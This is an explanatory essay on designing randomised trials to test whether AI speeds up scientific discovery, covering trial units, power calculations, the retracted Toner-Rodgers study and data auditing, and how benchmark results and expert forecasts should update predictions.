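However, a model of that generation could contribute to a discovery if its answers were easy enough to check. In December 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described FunSearch, which used a coding model no stronger than GPT-4 to write short programs, scored each program automatically and asked the model to improve the best ones. After about a million attempts, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, using arithmetic modulo 3, which beat the previous record of 496. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and supplied the outline that the model filled in. The model could be wrong almost every time because the scoring program could discard wrong answers quickly.

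## Designing a study that could show faster discovery

FunSearch and the proofs of 2026 show that AI can contribute to discoveries, but nobody can rerun the same years without AI to see what difference it made. A controlled study could measure that difference by giving AI to some scientists and not to others, then following both groups until their results had held up or failed. Such a study would be expensive and take years.

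### What to compare

The first choice is the unit, meaning what the study assigns to work with or without AI.

| Unit | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Quick and cheap, with hundreds of comparisons | Can't show whether projects finish sooner |
| Researcher | Shows how people use the time they save | Colleagues share ideas, tools and extra work |
| Laboratory | Includes checking, waiting and shared equipment | Needs many laboratories and several years |
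| Field | Includes peer review and duplicated work | Too few similar fields to compare |

Most trials have used short tasks or small groups. Huang, Long and Pi (2025) registered a ten-week trial of AI help with research writing in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*. *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing* (Ratkovic, 2026) describes a three-day trial of GPT-4 in which 22 early-career social scientists worked on manuscripts. If the two groups were equal in size, a trial that small would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was very large, at least about 1.25 standard deviations.

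A study of discovery is best designed to assign whole laboratories to use AI or not, because AI can save one person time and take up a colleague's. If colleagues in one laboratory were in different groups, a trial could count the time saved in the AI group and the extra checking in the control group. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four researchers tried to produce a paper in 100 minutes with AI tools. All three teams said they couldn't absorb the AI's output fast enough. Observers logged 33 uses of AI, and for 27 of them recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the result. One participant called AI a "multiplier for personal work not team work". The session had no comparison group, and the tight deadline may have caused much of the trouble.

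### Who gets the AI, and when

The study should assign the AI to laboratories at random, because early adopters may already be better funded or more ambitious. If every laboratory wants access, a staggered introduction is a good alternative. All of them get the AI eventually, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The wait has to be long enough for results to appear. Six months between groups would be too short for the liver team, which would still be waiting for its mice when the comparison ended.

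Some laboratories should also work without the AI. The main result of a 2026 paper on checking published social science is its title, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. A study that compared only the two kinds of AI team would have made AI assistance look like an improvement.

### AI feedback on 31,020 preprints

The largest trial of this kind offers both a design to follow and problems to avoid. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied preprints first posted on arXiv between January and June 2024, when GPT-4-level models were still among the best available. They randomly assigned the papers to two groups. Authors in one group received an email with a link to AI-written comments on their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check. Authors in the other group received no email.

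Over the next month, authors who got feedback posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the other group. That is an increase of 12.55 per cent, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the 15,542 papers that received feedback.

The trial is a good model because the researchers assigned the feedback at random and produced it by a fixed procedure, so the result doesn't depend on who chose to use AI or how well they used it. ArXiv also records every new version of a paper, so the researchers didn't have to rely on authors' memories. They did remove 3,320 papers after the random assignment because the authors had already posted a new version before the feedback went out. Removing papers after assignment can ruin a trial if the treatment affects which ones are removed, but it probably did little harm here because nobody had received feedback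 when those versions were posted.

The trial shows that AI feedback led authors to revise more, but it can't show that they discovered more, because a revision may fix anything from a fatal error to a misspelt name. Wang and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that authors who got feedback made more substantive changes. The email may also have worked partly as a reminder, since the other authors got no email. The feedback arrived after the research was finished, too late to change which experiments anyone ran.

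### Fixing outcomes and following them long enough

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure research productivity, which "do not move together". Researchers could therefore choose the most favourable one after seeing the results. Even if AI had no effect and the five measures were independent, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one showed a statistically significant difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by publicly naming one main outcome before the study starts.

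Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that it will measure discovery, though. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered a two-year trial with early-career economists. The main outcomes in their first registration were papers submitted, papers published, job satisfaction and work-life balance. These are sensible measures of a career, but the number of papers can rise while discovery stays flat, as it can in whole fields.

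Two years would also be too short for much laboratory science. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that approvals for work with patients or animals can take many months, and revisions after peer review can take years. Trials in physical laboratories are possible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, some with language models and others with only the internet. Eight weeks is long enough to see whether beginners can carry out known procedures, but too short to see whether scientists find something new.

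The study must also count the time spent checking AI output and the time lost to its errors. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the company's AI co-scientist, says that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. If AI saves the liver team two months of reading per project but gives one project in seven a false lead that wastes the 14 months of experiments, it saves no time overall.

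### The materials laboratory that nobody could identify

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to meet nearly all these requirements. It described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 221 teams in three waves, about six months apart and in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes.

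The design looked ideal because it assigned whole teams at random, had two years of records from before the tool arrived, and followed ideas through to prototypes. The shrinking gain was also plausible, since bottlenecks in the later stages would produce it. But the tool was not a language model, so even genuine results would have been weak evidence about GPT-4.

In May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper and asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The paper's percentages therefore can't serve as evidence, or even as a starting point for planning another study.

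Dugan and Lahart later investigated the case for the Wall Street Journal and reported in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the whole study appears to have been invented. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real, but that he had faked the agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M, two companies that might have fitted the description, told the newspaper that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. The number of teams also changed from 421 in an April 2024 draft to 221 in one from September.

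In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, the materials scientist Ben Shindel lists warning signs that a specialist might have caught. Few companies have that many people working on new materials, and fewer still divide them so evenly among metals, ceramics, polymers and biomaterials. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a trial of something so complicated. Shindel wrote this after MIT's announcement, when the signs were easier to see.

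Checking the paper's arithmetic would not have exposed the problem, because made-up data can be internally consistent. The paper reports that scientists logged an average of 7.8 activities a week over four years, for a total of more than 1.6 million entries. Multiplying 1,018 scientists by 7.8 entries and 208 weeks gives about 1.65 million, which agrees with the reported total.

### Letting outsiders check the data

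Someone other than the researcher has to confirm that the experiment took place. A company may have good reasons to stay anonymous in print, but it can identify itself to a journal or an independent auditor. The auditor should find the company's contact details without relying on the researcher, because anyone who controls a web address resembling the company's can send emails that seem to come from it. According to Dugan and Lahart, a United Nations agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the web address corningresearch.com.

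The auditor should also get the raw data directly from the laboratories, along with a dated list of each laboratory's group that was deposited before the study started. With such a list, a change from 421 teams to 221 would need an explanation. Finally, the auditor should trace a random sample of results back to laboratory notebooks, orders for materials and the people who did the work. If one result in ten were false and tracing always revealed it, checking 30 results would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false result.

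### A five-year study of reading and ideas

Suppose a funder wants to know whether automated literature review and idea generation speed up biology. It recruits laboratories that study disease, and each laboratory enters two small teams with fixed budgets. Each team registers a question, such as how to slow scarring in the liver, and states what would count as an answer. After the teams have registered, the funder randomly selects half of the laboratories to receive an AI system that reads the literature and proposes ideas.

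The study has three outcomes:

1. Time to a replicated result, the main outcome. The clock starts when a team begins reading and stops when an outside laboratory, which doesn't know the team's group, has repeated the main finding. If an idea fails, the team tries another and the clock keeps running, so time lost to bad ideas counts.
2. The share of projects that succeed, based on the first idea each team tests. This shows whether the AI helps teams choose better.
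3. A blind expert ranking. Specialists compare pairs of replicated results, one from each group, without knowing which is which. This guards against teams that finish sooner because they chose easier problems.

For the main outcome, a standard formula gives the number of replicated results the study needs across both groups:

results = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

R, used here as the measure of research speed-up, is the factor by which AI multiplies a team's chance of reaching a replicated result in any given month. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

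For a doubling (R = 2), the formula gives 66 results. To work out how many laboratories that requires, suppose half of the control teams reach a replicated result within five years. This is a guess, but the liver project takes 42 months even when its first idea works. If the monthly chance is constant, 75 per cent of the AI teams would reach a result in that time. That is 62.5 per cent of all teams, so the study needs about 105 teams. Two teams in one laboratory tend to do well or badly together, and a correlation of 0.2 between them raises the number by a fifth. If 15 per cent of laboratories drop out, the study needs about 150 teams, or 75 laboratories.

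| Speed-up to detect | Replicated results, if teams were independent | Laboratories, after all adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | about 75 |
| 1.5 | 191 | about 235 |
| 1.2 | 944 | about 1,250 |

A study with 75 laboratories could probably distinguish a doubling from no effect, but not a doubling from a smaller gain. The next table shows the 95 per cent confidence interval for three possible results.

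| Measured speed-up | With 75 laboratories | With 235 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

The larger study is better because it could rule out a doubling if the true gain were small. It could also detect a rise from 20 to about 34 per cent in the share of first ideas that succeed. The ranking would be less sensitive, because with about 100 pairs it would reliably show a difference only if experts preferred the AI group's result at least 64 per cent of the time.

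Checking the results would be very expensive. With a speed-up of 1.5, the larger study would produce about 230 replicated results. At nine months each, as in the liver example, the replications alone would take more than 170 years of laboratory work, spread over many laboratories. A funder could avoid most of this work by studying a field with quick experiments, such as machine learning, but the answer might not apply to research on mice.

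### Control laboratories that want AI too

METR's second trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, because developers didn't want to work without it. A five-year study would have the same problem, and control laboratories could also start using AI on their own. In the preprint trial, Wang and colleagues looked at authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI. A detector estimated that, within a year, language models had written or altered about 14 per cent of the text in new abstracts by those who had received no feedback.

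Even partial use of AI by the control group makes a speed-up much harder to detect. Suppose 90 per cent of the AI teams use the system and half of the control teams use something equally good. Use then differs by only 40 percentage points between the groups. If AI doubles the speed of everyone who uses it, the measured speed-up is about 2^0.4, or 1.32, and the study needs roughly six times as many results to detect it as it would if every AI team and no control team used AI.

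The best remedy is to let control laboratories use AI for coding and writing, and ask them only not to use it for reviewing the literature or proposing ideas on their registered question. The study would then measure the value of AI for literature review and idea generation, not the value of AI as a whole. Better pay and a promise of access to the system afterwards would help with recruitment. Before the assignment, the researchers should also ask each laboratory whether it would accept either group, and report how many refused and why. In the main analysis, they should keep every laboratory in its assigned group regardless of what it used, because moving those that broke the rules would undo the random assignment.

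### Models that change during the study

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how much AI helps its users, nearly all of them randomised trials. The median study had 110 participants. One recurring difficulty was that a company can update its model during a study, so early and late participants use different versions. One suggested solution is to keep a fixed version of the model.

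To find out what a GPT-4-level model can do, the study should use one that the researchers can download and run on their own computers, so that no company can change or withdraw it during the study. But a five-year study that began on the day of GPT-4's release would not produce an answer until March 2028, and few laboratories would agree to keep using such an old model until then.

A study of whether current AI speeds up research should update the system on fixed dates and record which version each team used. The result is then an average over several models. If laboratories join in different years, the researchers can also compare those that started with older models with those that started with newer ones. Adding a third group with a fixed model would answer both questions, but it would require about 50% more laboratories.

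### Results for and against

A measured speed-up of 2 or more would support the claim most strongly if it lasted into the later years and experts ranked the AI group's results at least as high as the others. If the whole confidence interval lay below 2, as it would with a measured speed-up of 1.2 in the larger study, the result would count against a substantial speed-up from these two uses of AI. A measured speed-up of 1.5 would show a real gain, but a doubling would be barely possible.

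The other two outcomes would help explain the result. If the AI teams finished sooner but experts ranked their results lower, the teams may have chosen easier problems. If more of their first ideas succeeded but replicated results came no sooner, checking the AI's work may have used up the time that better ideas saved.

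## Turning a test score into a forecast

People making plans in March 2023 couldn't wait for a five-year study, but they had GPT-4's scores, which could support two different forecasts. One, based on how high the scores were, was that GPT-4 itself would speed up science. The other, based on how much the scores had improved since GPT-3.5, was that some later model would.

Someone can consistently doubt that current models substantially speed up research and believe that future models will. Tao came close to this position in June 2023, when he warned that the models' mathematics was often nonsense but predicted that AI would be a trustworthy co-author by 2026.

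### Why the jump is better evidence than the score

GPT-4's bar exam score doesn't show whether GPT-4 saves a researcher more time than the researcher spends checking its work. The forecast from the trend can hold even if GPT-4 doesn't save time overall, as long as useful abilities keep improving until some later model does.

Comparing two models on the same test also removes some of the test's faults. Suppose that

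score = ability + distortion

where distortion is anything that flatters the model, such as practice questions in its training data. Then

rise in score = rise in ability + rise in distortion

If training on exam practice material inflated GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores equally, the gap between them is unaffected. But GPT-4 may have trained on more of it, which could widen the gap, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

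A single jump could also be a fluke, but by 2023 there was a longer series of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Planned Obsolescence reports that GPT-3 scored 44 per cent in 2020, the best model of June 2022 scored 68, and GPT-4 scored 86.4.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) recommends measuring how fast a technology has improved, extending the trend, and then looking for reasons it might change. He calls this first-order forecasting. A zeroth-order forecast starts from today's best model and adds whatever improvement feels reasonable, which he thinks underestimates progress in a fast-moving field.

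The trend has weaknesses too. Progress could stall, and a rise in exam scores doesn't show when a model will become useful.

### How far a result should move a forecast

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to the claim that GPT-4 can double the speed of research in some field. She thinks a model that could do so would have a 90 per cent chance of passing the bar exam. But a model that couldn't might well pass too, so she puts the chance of a pass at 60 per cent if the claim is false. After GPT-4 passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the claim:

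(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

A good result in a randomised trial of real projects would be much harder to explain if the claim were false. The table shows how each result on its own would change the starting estimate of 20 per cent.

| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the exam | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Fails the exam | 10% | 40% | 6% |
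| Good trial result | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Poor trial result | 30% | 90% | 8% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 for the exam pass and 7 for the good trial. A failed exam would have changed the forecast more than the pass did, because a model that could double research speed would rarely fail.

A model that passes one exam usually passes similar ones, so a fifth pass adds very little evidence. Even if five passes were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 7.6, slightly more than the ratio for one good trial.

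Suppose the forecaster also gives a 20 per cent chance to the claim that some model will double research speed within ten years. She thinks a jump as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 60 per cent likely if the claim is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false. The jump then raises her forecast to 43 per cent. Someone who thinks large jumps often occur without such a speedup might say the jump is 40 per cent likely if the claim is false, which would raise the forecast only to 27 per cent.

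### What researchers expected in 2023

Most recorded forecasts from this period concern later models, not what GPT-4 would do for science. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 about when various tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each task reached a 50 per cent chance of feasibility.

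| Task | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Partly reached |
| Research and write such a paper | 2042 | Disputed |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2045 | Reached |
| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Reached |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

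The researchers got both the dates and the order wrong. They expected famous mathematics problems to be the last of the four, but AI solved some while experts were still rejecting research papers written by agents.

The dates also depended on the question's wording. Respondents asked to name the year by which AI would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task put a 50% chance 17 years away. Among those asked for the probability by a given year, the 50% point was 34 years away.

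In the survey question closest to ours, respondents judged an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, it could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. GPT-4 doesn't do nearly all research and development, so the answer doesn't apply to it.

Steinhardt came much closer on mathematics by extending trends. In 2023 he predicted that by 2030 AI would outcompete most professional mathematicians on work that a computer could check. In machine learning, he expected models to run experiments and write them up while people chose the direction. He expected the models to be limited by their uneven skills, their need for supervision, and the cost of experiments.

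### Most people expected too little

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and subject specialists predicted AI's results on four tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists gave it 24.6 per cent. Across all the tournament's subjects, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

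The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. So forecasters who underestimate progress in software can still overestimate progress that depends on building physical equipment.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94 per cent by September.

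Todd blames part of his error on treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. Suppose a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 32 per cent after another 18 months. Someone who expects it to gain two points every six months would forecast only 10 per cent.

Forecasters did not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median FrontierMath forecast of 40 per cent for 2025, against an actual score of 40.7. But the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

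Todd's review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. The review covers AI's abilities, use and revenue, but not the speed of research. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The record is therefore a good reason to expect later models to improve quickly, but a weaker reason to expect science to speed up as quickly.

People can overestimate how much current tools help, as the experts did in their forecasts for METR's first trial, and still underestimate the next model.

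### What the June 2026 panel was asked

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and if so, when. The institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

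The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are not forecasts of when AI will speed up science, because AI could double the pace of research in mathematics or biology and still not count as AGI under this definition if it failed in one unrelated occupation.

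The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take an expert. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Mistaking the test for the work

A benchmark result can beat expert forecasts without showing much about research. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, whose median prediction for the best 2026 score on a set of hard coding problems was 14 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

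METR's better-known measure of task length, which requires success only half the time, is also easy to misread. Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that it covers clearly specified software work. The people who set the comparison times were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. A 12-hour task could then take the person who would normally do it little more than an hour.

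When models succeed half the time on tasks of a given difficulty, METR's rule of thumb is that they always complete about a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. A second attempt therefore won't necessarily fix a failure.

### Assuming that science will stay slow

Slow progress in the past also doesn't prove that later models will change nothing. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the same panel, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Experts gave this a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

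At a steady rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one between the survey and the end of 2030 would be about 19 per cent. The experts' forecast was therefore close to one that assumes AI doesn't change the pace. AI solved two of the problems within about 14 months of the survey. Some low forecasts may have been more sensible than they look, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which some forecasters thought made an early date almost impossible.

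In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked over dinner on 19 November 2026 whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to news of such a proof.

Slow research in the past is still useful evidence about its future pace if the cause of the slowness remains. A better model can help when a problem needs more thought than people have had time to give it, but it can do much less to shorten a clinical trial.

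### Signs to watch

A forecast should change only when a result differs from what the forecaster already expected. For example, Wiblin reports that the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every four months. That is an eightfold rise each year, so another eightfold rise over the next year should not change the forecast. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen to be larger than ordinary noise or the expected trend.

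| Sign | Position or current expectation | Change that should move a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials of whole research projects | No reliable result yet | Up for a speed-up of at least 1.5 with a confidence interval entirely above 1; down for an interval entirely below 1.5 |
| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Differs by field | Up if it passes half in a laboratory science |
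| Overall pace at an AI company | "Well short of" a doubling at Anthropic in April 2026 | Up for a doubling that lasts a year, with the method published |
| Length of software task completed half the time | At least 16 hours in spring 2026 | Up for a rise of more than 16-fold in a year; down for less than fourfold |
| AI-discovered drugs that pass mid-stage trials | Too few to judge | Up if the pass rate is half as high again as for other drugs, across at least 50 drugs |
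| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs | Experts expect 5% in 2030 | Up if it reaches 10% by then and several drugs contribute |
| Share of physics, materials and medical papers that engage with AI | 3% in 2022; experts expect about 30% in 2030 | None on its own, because it measures use |

The number of drugs matters because small samples vary a lot. If 30 per cent of drugs normally pass mid-stage trials, we would expect 15 out of 50 to pass. Luck alone would produce 22 or more passes only about one time in 40. Several drugs should contribute to the sales figure because a single bestseller could double it.

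These signs will arrive at different times. Companies release new models every few months, while a drug may take years to reach the market. The early signs will therefore mostly be about what AI systems can do, and they should change forecasts for mathematics and software more than forecasts for medicine. Another proof of a famous conjecture should barely change the forecast for liver research, because AI has already produced such proofs.
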